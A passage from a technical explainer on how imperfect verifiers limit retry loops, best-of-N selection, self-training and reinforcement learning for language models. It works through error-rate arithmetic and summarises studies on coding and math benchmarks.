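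The errors accumulate, even though every attempt is independent and the verifier never changes, because the mix of tasks still in the loop changes. The verifier soon accepts an answer on most of the easy tasks, and these leave the loop. After nine rejections, 85% of the remaining tasks are hard ones, on which most accepted answers are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong therefore rises from 30% on the first attempt to 51% on the tenth.

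The stopping rule compares the value of the next attempt's accepted answers with their cost. On attempt *k*, a task is still in the loop with probability (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1), and the attempt adds *a* − *c* × *b* on average. The attempt is worth making if the average of

(*a* − *c* × *b*) × (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1)

over all tasks is positive. In the example, with *c* = 1, the easy tasks contribute 0.15 × 0.77^(*k* − 1) and the hard ones −0.03 × 0.932^(*k* − 1). The sum turns negative at *k* = 10. If each attempt also has a computing cost, the loop should stop sooner.

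Equivalently, the loop should continue as long as the precision of the answers accepted on the next attempt is above *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the required precision is 67% and the loop should stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the required precision is 80%. Even the first attempt reaches only 70%, so in that case it is best not to use this generator and verifier at all.

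For any one task, the sign of *a* − *c* × *b* is the same on every attempt. If computation is free, a developer who knew each task's solve rate would therefore retry either without limit or not at all. A limit such as nine attempts is a compromise for developers who cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones. In the example, retrying only the easy tasks and skipping the hard ones would raise the net result from 1,915 to 3,261, so even a rough estimate of difficulty may help more than a carefully chosen limit.

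### Weaker models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+

Stroebl and colleagues tested the ceiling on two coding benchmarks. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites to judge whether programs were correct. On HumanEval+, they collected at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 1,000 from the weak model Command Light, which often produced no passing program. On MBPP+, they used at least 50. After removing tasks whose test suites were broken or contradicted each other, they had 150 tasks from HumanEval+ and 321 from MBPP+.

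Among programs that passed the original tests, accuracy rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. For several of the weaker models, the passing programs were still less accurate than a single, unverified attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, so no number of retries would have let these models catch up. Most of the gap came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and on these tasks the accuracy of passing programs rose even more steeply with single-attempt accuracy.

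Stroebl and colleagues looked for the best number of attempts by taking 200 samples per task from models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families and shuffling them 1,000 times. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. They also found many tasks that a model nearly always solved and many that it rarely solved, and errors accumulate when difficulty is split this way.

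Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B has a solve rate of 87% on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the benchmark, and 13% on hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. With these figures, the stopping rule allows three attempts at a cost of 0.7, two at a cost of 1 and one at a cost of 2. At a cost of 10, it allows none, and the researchers found the same for almost all their models. But the best limit was much higher for some of the real models. Errors accumulated quickly for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, and the researchers could not explain why.

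Stroebl and colleagues say weaker models have a higher false positive rate, but they plot precision, the share of passing programs that are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used the same samples to calculate the actual false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises with model strength. Across 17 models on HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a replication, but it is a different finding. Stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass, even though their passing programs are more often correct.

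Both results can be true, as the earlier comparison of a weak and a strong generator showed. A weak model's ceiling is lower because it is rarely right, not because its mistakes are harder to catch. This counts against the suggestion by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models write more fragile code. A plausible alternative is that strong models often make small mistakes, such as mishandling an unusual input, that a short test suite misses.

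The experiment has several limits, most of which the authors state. It covers only short coding tasks with human-written tests, whereas many real systems would have to generate their own tests. The verifier had no false negatives because the authors excluded tasks where comparing the two test suites revealed any. They did not examine whether the models had seen the benchmarks in training, and they did not try refining programs that had already passed the tests or making the samples more varied. They also have no evidence on how much harm wrong programs do in practice. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison between particular models is out of date, but the ceiling applies to any generator.

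### More samples, other generators or more checking

In the example with 10,000 tasks, a limit of nine attempts returns 4,393 correct and 2,478 wrong answers. Doubling the limit to 18 gives 5,097 correct and 3,450 wrong answers. Keeping the limit at nine but halving the FPR to 2.5% gives 4,702 correct and 1,348 wrong answers. If wrong answers do no harm, the extra attempts are the better choice. The better verifier is preferable once a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

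*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* turns this kind of comparison into a planning method called SPLIT. A developer first collects a pilot set, usually 8 to 64 labelled samples per task, with the verifier's verdicts. From these, SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies, how much different generators' failures overlap, and how the verifier's errors depend on the task. It then predicts the success rate of every combination within the budget and picks the one with the highest. The study tested the method on existing public data, using half the tasks for calibration and half for evaluation. The table shows how many percentage points each choice lost compared with the best combination in hindsight.

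| Decision | SPLIT | A fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to sample, MATH with a simulated verifier | 0.54 | 12.35 (always the strongest model) |
| Which models to sample, CodeContests with public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 (always the strongest model) |
| How many judge verdicts per answer, MATH-500 | 0.06 | 1.69 (always nine) |
| How many judge verdicts per answer, GPQA | 0.02 | 2.58 (always one) |
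| How strict a threshold, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | 2.62 (always 0.5) |

These figures slightly overstate SPLIT's performance, because they come from the best or nearly the best version for each setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that chose its own verifier model lost 0.56 points, and one that assumed the same error rates for every task lost 2.36. SPLIT's advantage over the strongest model on CodeContests was not statistically significant. The large difference on MATH arose mainly because the rule can't draw even one sample from the strongest model when the budget is small. With a budget of four units, where one unit is the price of a sample from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, SPLIT drew three samples from that model and reached 36%.

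Extra samples from one generator help less than one would expect from their number, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. The small Llama model solved an average of 27% of the MATH problems per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but measured coverage was 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

A second generator helps if it is better than the first on the tasks that the first still fails. However, models often fail on the same tasks. The solve rates of the small Llama model and Gemma-7B, another open model, had a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent.

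Whether more verdicts per answer help depends on how the judges' errors overlap. Taking the majority of *k* verdicts raises a system's ceiling only if the FPR falls relative to the TPR. The study drew verdicts at random from eight language model judges and compared one verdict per answer with nine. On MATH-500, nine verdicts raised the FPR from 50.7% to 53.4% and the TPR from 93.1% to 95.5%. The FPR grew by the larger factor, so the extra verdicts did not help. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote reinforces such mistakes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut the FPR by a quarter and raised the TPR by 7%. This added 1.2 points to the success rate with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64.

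A strict verifier can also lower the success rate when there are too few samples. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent repaired 32.5% of the faults with one attempt at each. Filtering these attempts through a model judge with a threshold of 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

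A developer with many tasks must also decide how to divide a budget among them. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) recommend attempting each task once, removing those whose answers the verifier accepts, and sending the rest to the back of the queue. They prove that this solves more tasks on a fixed budget than working on each task until it is solved, because a failed attempt suggests that a task is hard. They say the advantage holds for any verifier with a positive J.

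In the running example, with 1,000 attempts and a large supply of tasks, making one attempt per task returns about 105 correct and 45 wrong answers. Retrying each task until the verifier accepts an answer gets through only about 105 tasks, with 58 correct and 47 wrong answers. Spreading the attempts nearly doubles the correct answers without adding wrong ones. This approach suits work in which any solved task is as valuable as any other, such as collecting training data. If the list of tasks is short, the queue soon contains mostly hard tasks, and the developer again has to decide when to stop.

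### When the verifier is weak

Retrying and selecting answers don't change the generator's solve rate on the task at hand. With a weak verifier, that rate limits what retrying can achieve. If the generator solves the task in 20% of attempts, a verifier that accepts every correct answer but rejects only 25% of wrong ones can raise final accuracy to at most 25%. One that rejects 75% of wrong answers can raise it to 50%.

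*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) instead spends computation on improving the generator for one problem at a time. It uses two trainable add-ons to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One, the proposer, reads the target problem and writes related practice problems, each with a reference program that produces the expected outputs for test inputs. The other, the solver, attempts the practice problems and learns from the results. The proposer earns the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right half the time. This training does not use the target problem's verifier.

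The experiment used recent programming competition problems from LiveCodeBench that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. It compared seven verifiers. Four were artificial and rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. The other three used the public tests, the private tests, or both, and the verifier that used both served as the oracle. Each method submitted eight programs per problem and was scored by the share of accepted programs that were correct.

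Self-play had the highest average score with every verifier, and its lead grew as the verifier became weaker. With no verifier, self-play raised the score by 35 percentage points. Resampling from the original model improved with more samples mainly when the verifier was strong, as the formula predicts.

Self-play still needs a generator that solves the target problem fairly often. On problems that Qwen3-8B solved no more than 10% of the time, the gain was close to zero. With the strongest verifiers, self-play did slightly worse than resampling, because a strong verifier can pick out a rare correct program. The method also requires training again for each problem, so it makes sense only where a single solution is worth that much compute. The results support retrying when the verifier is strong, and improving the generator when the verifier is weak but the generator already succeeds some of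 the time.

### Why the highest score may not be the best answer

Many verifiers produce a score, which a developer can turn into a verdict by accepting only answers that score above a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the lower left, where the verifier accepts nothing, to the upper right, where it accepts everything.

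A retry loop with a fixed threshold uses one point on this curve. Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by TPR/FPR, which is the slope of the line from the start of the curve to that point. Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, and the more samples it draws, the higher the winning score tends to be, so the choice depends on a smaller part of the curve near an FPR of zero. For very large N, the multiplier is the slope of the curve at its starting point. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves the equivalent result for scores, that the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the precision among the answers with the very highest scores, provided this precision converges.

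That small part of the curve barely affects results with few samples. Suppose the generator solves a task 20% of the time, and three verifiers each give a high score to 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. They differ only in how they rank the high-scoring answers. The first gives them all the same score, so best-of-N chooses among them at random. The second gives an even higher score to 0.1% of all wrong answers, perhaps because they contain a phrase that it overrates. The third gives the extra-high score to 1% of all correct answers and to no wrong ones.

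| Samples | All high scores equal | A few wrong answers on top | A few correct answers on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| 100 | 82.6% | 76.5% | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 82.6% | 37.2% | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | 82.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With 10,000 samples per task, the accuracy of these verifiers ranges from zero to 100%, but an experiment with ten samples per task would need many thousands of tasks to distinguish them. A retry loop that accepts every high-scoring answer has the same 82.6% ceiling with each of them, and summary measures of the whole ROC curve, such as the area under it, would also be nearly the same. To predict the effect of 1,000 samples, a developer has to know how accurate the verifier is on answers with the top 0.1% of scores, and a random set of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about one of these.

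Experiments with real scores also show that the highest-scoring answers can be good or bad. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested a score that combines many reward models and judges. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest score gave an accuracy of 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% when the system chose among answers that the judges had accepted. On GPQA, the same method reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from using a single judge verdict per answer. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates fits the middle column of the table.

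SPLIT's forecasts were weakest for this kind of selection. On SWE-bench Verified, small changes in its assumptions about the highest scores moved its prediction for choosing the highest-scoring repair from 5 points too high to 7 points too low. A simple curve fitted to the pilot results did better on average, although the longest test involved only 16 attempts.

### Limiting the influence of the score

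In best-of-N, a rare answer can win just because it has the highest score. Weighted voting prevents this by also counting how often each answer occurs. The system groups solutions by their final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the highest total. With many samples, an answer's total is proportional to how often the generator produces it, multiplied by its average score. A correct answer that appears 10% of the time can therefore beat a wrong one that appears 30% of the time only if its average score is more than three times as high.

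Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared this with best-of-N, with a simple majority vote, and with a variant called pessimistic verification. The variant starts from the average score of each answer's group and subtracts a penalty for small groups:

value of an answer = average score − α × ln N / (group size + 1)

The paper sets α to 0.5. Suppose one of 32 solutions gives an answer with a score of 0.95, and twelve others agree on a different answer with an average score of 0.60. Best-of-N chooses the single solution's answer. Pessimistic verification lowers that answer's value to 0.08 and the other's to 0.47, so it chooses the answer the twelve solutions share. Weighted voting also chooses the shared answer, because its scores add up to 7.2, compared with 0.95 for the single solution.

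The generator in the experiment was a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and the verifier was a scoring model with 1.5 billion. The tests were AIME (a mathematics competition for American school students), the mathematics part of the LiveBench benchmark, and GPQA. The table shows accuracy with 32 samples per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
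| Single sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-N did worse than a majority vote without any verifier on all three mathematics tests. Combining the verifier's scores with a vote did better than either method. The improvement over the majority vote was small. On AIME 2025 it was 2.5 points, which is less than one problem, since each year's AIME papers contain only 30. But checking all 32 solutions took only 2% as much computation as generating them.

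A verifier that writes out its reasoning uses much more computation. In the same study, checking the 32 solutions once with such a model took about one and a half times as much computation as generating them. On smaller compute budgets, it was better to generate more samples and use the scores that took little computation. The reasoning verifier did better only on large budgets, after the benefit of further samples had begun to level off.

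Voting fails when the generator usually makes the same mistake, because a rare correct answer can't get enough votes. It also requires answers that a program can compare. For code, Yoshiyama and colleagues grouped programs by the outputs they produce on the same inputs. This method worked about as well as self-play when the correct group was the largest, much less well when it was the second largest, and not at all when it was third or lower.

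Where voting isn't possible, a rejection rule can limit how much selection changes the generator's output. Mukherjee and colleagues take their limit from Huang and colleagues' *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). For every answer, they divide the probability that the system returns it by the probability that the generator produces it. The average of this ratio over the returned answers must not exceed a number β. To stay within the limit, their algorithm sometimes returns an answer the verifier has rejected.

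The limit protects against rare answers with misleadingly high scores. In the example where 0.1% of wrong answers receive the top score, those answers make up 0.08% of the generator's output. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples returns one of them almost every time. If β is 5, the limit keeps them to at most 6.3% of what the system returns, however many samples it draws. This bound is √(β × p), where p is their share of the generator's output.

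The protection can lower accuracy on hard tasks. A plain retry loop stays within the limit only if the verifier accepts at least 1/β of the samples, which is 20% when β is 5. The loop meets this condition on the task with a 20% solve rate, where the verifier accepts 23%. On the task with a 2% solve rate, the verifier accepts only 6.8%, so the rule would return an accepted answer 57% of the time and a rejected one otherwise. Returning rejected answers lowers accuracy when the verifier's J is positive.

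Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that rejection rules work better under a tight limit and best-of-N works better under a loose one. A tight limit makes sense when the developer has not checked the verifier's highest scores. With a pass/fail verifier whose error rates are known, a plain retry loop with a sensible stopping point is simpler and more accurate.

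## Building training data from accepted answers

Retrying does not change the generator. If a developer trains it on the accepted answers, it should need fewer attempts on later tasks, but it also learns from any wrong answers the verifier accepted.

### The procedure and its choices

A full version of the filter-and-train loop has seven steps:

1. Set some tasks aside for testing, ideally with a more reliable verifier than the one that filters the data.
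2. Measure the verifier's precision on the current generator's answers.
3. Sample a fixed number of answers to every training task.
4. Run the verifier and discard what it rejects.
5. Remove duplicates and keep at most a set number of accepted answers per task.
6. Fine-tune the original base model on these answers.
7. Test the new model on the tasks set aside. If it beats the previous model, go back to step 2 with the new one. Otherwise stop and keep the previous model.

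The second step is easy to skip. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform on which a language model judged whether each training set was diverse enough to use. The judge was ignoring half its instructions, but the operators assumed it worked because it always returned a score.

For the other choices, the usual references are still two older systems, STaR and ReST-EM. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues took only the model's most likely answer to each problem. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) introduced ReST-EM, which sampled 32 answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a coding data set. They kept at most ten accepted answers per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the data. Only about 5,000 of the MATH problems yielded a correct answer. The team avoided STaR's method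 of giving the model the right answer as a hint, because in early trials it produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

Like STaR, ReST-EM restarted from the base model in every round. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing to train the latest model. The two methods did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, which was not part of the training.

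Several rounds can work better than one large round. On MATH, a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, however, the second round made the model worse on new problems even though its results on the training problems kept improving, so the pass rate on training problems is a poor guide to when to stop. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH. STaR ran for 16 rounds on addition problems and reached 89.5%, but Zelikman and colleagues drew 10,000 problems from a pool of 50,000 for each round.

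### Repeated rounds in the ideal case

Suppose that training makes the model produce each accepted answer exactly as often as it appears in the data. One round then multiplies an answer's relative frequency by *v*, the probability that the verifier accepts that answer, and *n* rounds multiply it by *v*^*n*.

If the verifier's errors are random and independent across rounds, *v* is the TPR for every correct answer and the FPR for every wrong one. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by TPR/FPR, which is 19 for the verifier in the earlier examples. A solve rate of 20% rises to 82.6% after one round and 98.9% after two. On a task with a 2% solve rate, the first three rounds give 27.9%, 88.0% and 99.3%, whereas a retry loop with the same verifier cannot exceed 27.9%.

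The second round helps because every answer in the data has now passed two independent checks. A developer could skip the training and get the same precision by running the verifier twice on each answer.

If errors are persistent, *v* is either 0 or 1. After the first round, the model produces only answers that the verifier accepts, so every answer passes in the second round and precision stays at 82.6%.

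Real verifiers probably make both kinds of error. The last column of the table assumes that the verifier always accepts 1% of the wrong answers and makes random errors on all others. Its TPR and initial FPR are the same as before.

| Rounds | All errors random | All errors persistent | Random errors, but 1% of wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
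| 2 | 98.9% | 82.6% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 82.6% | 95.5% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 82.6% | 93.7% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 82.6% | 65.8% |

In the mixed case, the model improves for three rounds and then slowly gets worse. In every round, the verifier rejects 5% of correct answers but accepts certain wrong answers every time, so these eventually outnumber the correct ones. No developer would run 50 rounds, but the example shows that repeated filtering favours whatever the verifier accepts most reliably, whether or not it is correct.

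The calculation treats each task separately and assumes enough samples that no correct answer disappears by chance. It also assumes that training erases all trace of the earlier model, so restarting from the base model makes no difference. Most importantly, it leaves out generalization. A trained model writes new answers, including to tasks that contributed no data. Correct examples from other tasks may teach the model to avoid a mistake that one task's tests accept, or the model may learn a faulty habit from one task and apply it to others.

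### The long-run limit

A small example shows how generalization changes the result. Suppose the right value is 10, the verifier accepts anything from 9 to 12, and the generator's values scatter around 9 with a standard deviation of 1. In each round, the generator's centre moves to the average of the accepted values, but the scatter stays the same. With many samples, the centre moves to 9.8, 10.1, 10.3 and 10.4, approaching 10.5, the middle of the accepted range. The error shrinks from 1 to about 0.1 in two rounds and then grows towards 0.5. Further rounds have an effect even though the verifier always gives the same value the same verdict, because the generator keeps producing new values.

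In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result for linear regression. If the number of accepted samples grows from round to round, the model converges to the verifier's "knowledge center" (10.5 in the example). A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the value the model converges to. In a single round, filtering reduces random variation in the estimate but can bias it. Training with a slightly biased verifier may therefore help at first, then stop helping, and finally reverse part of the gain.

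Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping only the 10% of images of each digit that a second network, the verifier, scored as most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached a score of 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on those 60,000 images. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

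Their test on a language model is less informative about biased verifiers. It ran for 15 rounds on news summaries, selecting those most similar to human-written references. Results rose and then levelled off even though this selection served as an oracle, so a plateau alone does not show that the verifier is at fault.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) compared filters for selecting solutions to train on over five rounds of training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and tested each model on MATH-500. The base model scored 45.5%. Without a filter, accuracy fell to 41.4% by the fifth round. With a filter that checked only the final answer, accuracy peaked at 47.2% in the second round and fell to 46.2% by the fifth. With a filter that also checked the arithmetic, the logical flow and the problem's constraints, accuracy kept improving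 and reached 51.2%. In the first round, this filter rejected about 34% of the solutions with a correct final answer.

An answer checker can therefore be right about every answer and still let faulty reasoning into the training data. The decline from 47.2% to 46.2% is a difference of only five problems, so it may be chance. The five-point gap between the two filters in the last round is better evidence.

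### How accurate the filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a threshold for questions with two possible answers. A simple classifier trained on unlimited filtered data learns the right rule if the generator's error rate is below

1 / (1 + FPR/TPR)

and the exact opposite of the right rule if it is above. Rearranged, the condition is that more than half of the accepted answers are correct. The verifier from the earlier examples can therefore cope with a generator that is wrong up to 95% of the time, the point at which its precision is 50%.

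A precision of 51% is enough in this setting because the classifier fits one rule to all the examples rather than reproducing each one, so the correct majority determines the rule. By the same reasoning, a precision below 50% may be enough on tasks with many possible answers, as long as the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If most of the answers that a task's tests accept share the same mistake, training on them can't correct it.

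Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which a program can check exactly. This model, the generator, learned from 200,000 examples and was right about 20% of the time. They trained new models on up to 10 million of its answers. Without a filter, the new models were worse than the generator, even with 10 million answers. When an oracle filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

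Feng and colleagues also tried filters that accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator when this share fell to about 54%, and only about 32% of the accepted answers were correct at that point. The formula would have required this share, the FPR, to be below 25%. That gap is considerable, though Feng and colleagues consider the match close. The gap may exist partly because the formula describes learning the task perfectly, while the experiment tested only whether the new model was better than the generator.

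More data can make results worse when the filter is weak. In a simulation with limited data, the weakest filter gave its best results at around 10,000 examples and worse results beyond that. A better generator is also not necessarily a better filter. When Llama-3 selected among news summaries written by Llama-2, the results were no better than with random selection, although Llama-3 writes better summaries.

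### Which tasks and answers reach the data

False negatives do little harm to precision, but they change which tasks the model trains on. Suppose a developer samples 32 answers per task. With a TPR of 0.95, the verifier accepts at least one correct answer for 99.9% of tasks with a 20% solve rate and 46% of tasks with a 2% solve rate. If it rejects half of all correct answers at random, these figures fall to 97% and 28%. The training data loses few of the easy tasks but about 40% of the hard ones, which are the tasks the model can learn the most from.

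Persistent false negatives also bias the training data towards the forms of answer that the verifier accepts. If an answer matcher rejects every answer that ends in a full stop, the data will contain no such answers, and the model will learn to omit the full stop. This is harmless, but a test that requires one arbitrary design choice teaches the model to guess that choice.

Limiting the number of accepted answers kept per task reduces the skew towards easy tasks but lowers precision. In the example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks and 32 samples per task, keeping every accepted answer gives a precision of 70%, and 23% of the data comes from hard tasks. Keeping one answer per task raises the hard tasks' share to 47% but lowers precision to 57%, because most accepted answers to hard tasks are wrong.

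The limit instead raises precision when a few bad test suites cause all the errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have tests that accept everything, the other tests are perfect, and the generator solves each task 20% of the time. A developer who samples 32 answers per task and keeps all the accepted ones gets 32 from each badly tested task but only about six from each of the others, and 17% of the data is wrong. A limit of ten answers per task reduces that share to 6%, and a limit of one reduces it to 4%. Wrong programs can also be worse in other ways. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the HumanEval tests followed naming and formatting instructions less well than correct programs did.

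A developer should therefore look at how errors are distributed across tasks before setting the limit. A task on which nearly every answer passes may be easy, or its tests may check almost nothing.

### An audit of training tasks for coding agents

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined these errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks from GitHub. They audited 2,265 tasks with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models read each test and marked any check that might reject a correct repair. For each of these checks, they wrote an alternative repair that followed the problem description. The check counted as faulty only if it rejected that repair when the tests ran.

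The models judged the tests for 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had tests that rejected correct repairs. These tasks were concentrated among those that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had faulty tests, compared with 20% of those it solved sometimes. Some of these verdicts may be too harsh. Two of the researchers checked 45 marked details by hand and agreed that the task description left 33 of them unspecified.

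In one task from pandas, a Python library, the description asks for a warning that a feature will be removed but doesn't specify the wording. The test requires the exact sentence that the project's developers chose. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that used this sentence passed. A filter-and-train loop would keep those two and discard the other six, four of which failed only this test.

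Wrong repairs also passed. In an audit of 512 tasks, models judged at least 26% of the distinct passing patches to be wrong, and a test run confirmed each case. Another 37% remained undecided. Two researchers checked 15 of the confirmed cases by hand, and one judged 10 of the patches wrong and the other 12. The true share could therefore be below 26%, but it could also be well above that if many of the undecided patches are wrong.

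Zhang and colleagues then trained the 9-billion-parameter model on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, instead of filter-and-train. Three of the sets matched in difficulty, and the fourth, which left out tasks that were never solved, was easier. The table shows the share of new tasks solved per attempt.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
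|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks improved results on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Leaving out tasks the model never solved did not reliably help, because they gave almost no training signal. The harmful tasks were faulty ones that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about a fifth of the groups it learned from.

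The same should be true of a filter-and-train loop, which leaves out tasks without an accepted answer. The size of the benefit may differ, because GRPO makes a wrongly rejected answer less likely, whereas a filter only omits it. False negatives therefore probably do less harm in filtering.

The extra tests against wrong patches made no measurable difference, but the experiment was a weak test of their value because they caught only a quarter of the wrong patches and the benchmarks' own tests also accept some. With three runs per set, the results for original and audited tasks overlap on each benchmark, but when averaged across both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks.

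The pass rate on training attempts was highest for the data set that excluded never-solved tasks, which also had the smallest average gain on new tasks. The pass rate fell when the researchers added tests, even though the model's behaviour hardly changed. A developer can't use the pass rate to choose between data sets, because it depends on the same tests whose quality is in question.

### Preference training with a frozen verifier

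A verifier that gives scores can also supply pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) used DPO for one round of self-training on questions about images. The model wrote four answers to each question, and the verifier, a fixed Gemini model without access to the right answer, scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected one.

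On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 9.6 points on questions the model had trained on and 8.0 points on new ones. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions in many subjects, Lin tried the method with three models and two verifiers. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| How the pairs were chosen | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
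| All pairs, ranked by the verifier | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Only pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 0.9 | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| All pairs, ranked by the answer key | +6.7 | +0.8 |

On MMMU, what the model learned from 700 questions hardly carried over to new ones. Even pairs ranked by the answer key raised accuracy on new questions by only 0.8 points, so the verifier was not the main obstacle, although its mistakes turned that small gain into a small loss. A developer who tested only on the training questions would have concluded that the verifier worked on both benchmarks.

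Ranking prefers some answer even if all four are wrong, whereas an accept-or-reject filter can reject them all. For one combination of model and verifier, only 58% of questions had a correct answer among the four, and the preferred answer was correct in 41% of the usable pairs. Requiring the preferred answer to score at least 0.9 raised this to 64%. Selecting pairs with a large gap between the two scores slightly lowered precision, since a gap can be large because the rejected answer is very bad.

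The most damaging error is a reversed pair, in which the preferred answer is wrong and the rejected one is right. At the start of training, it pushes the model in the opposite direction from the correct pair. If a share ρ of otherwise identical pairs is reversed at random, the average push shrinks to 1 − 2ρ of its full size, or 76% when 12% of pairs are reversed. Random reversals therefore only slow learning as long as they affect fewer than half the pairs, but systematic errors can change its direction. In one MMMU case, the update from correctly ranked pairs pointed partly towards better results on new questions (a cosine of 0.31, where 1 means the same direction). The verifier's update pointed slightly away from them (−0.13), and adding the score requirement raised the cosine to 0.22.

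The differences on new MMMU questions are small. The average loss of 1.4 points is about three of the 200 test questions. In all six combinations, the score requirement did better than using all pairs. Lin reports this as statistically significant, but the six combinations share the same test questions, so they are not independent. Three repeated runs with the smallest model support the result, with the score requirement ahead by an average of 3.5 points with one verifier and 2.0 with the other. Lin left training over several rounds to future work, so the experiment does not show whether the losses would grow.

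## Reinforcement learning with an imperfect verifier

When the verifier rejects correct answers, reinforcement learning makes them less likely, whereas a filter-and-train loop only leaves them out of the training data. But reinforcement learning can make progress even when most accepted answers are wrong, as long as the verifier's errors are random. Persistent errors can stop or reverse that progress.

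### One step with a wrong answer accepted

Suppose a model writes a group of eight answers to a problem, three correct and five wrong, and the verifier accepts the three correct answers and one wrong one. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the rest of its group. Here the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the four accepted answers have an advantage of +1 and become more likely, while the four rejected ones have −1 and become less likely.

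The accepted wrong answer gets an advantage of +1, the same as each correct answer. The other four wrong answers get −1, so the average for wrong answers is −0.6. This gap of 1.6 between correct and wrong answers moves the model towards correct answers. With a perfect verifier, the gap would have been 2.07. If the verifier had rejected one correct answer and accepted no wrong ones, the gap would have been 1.54.

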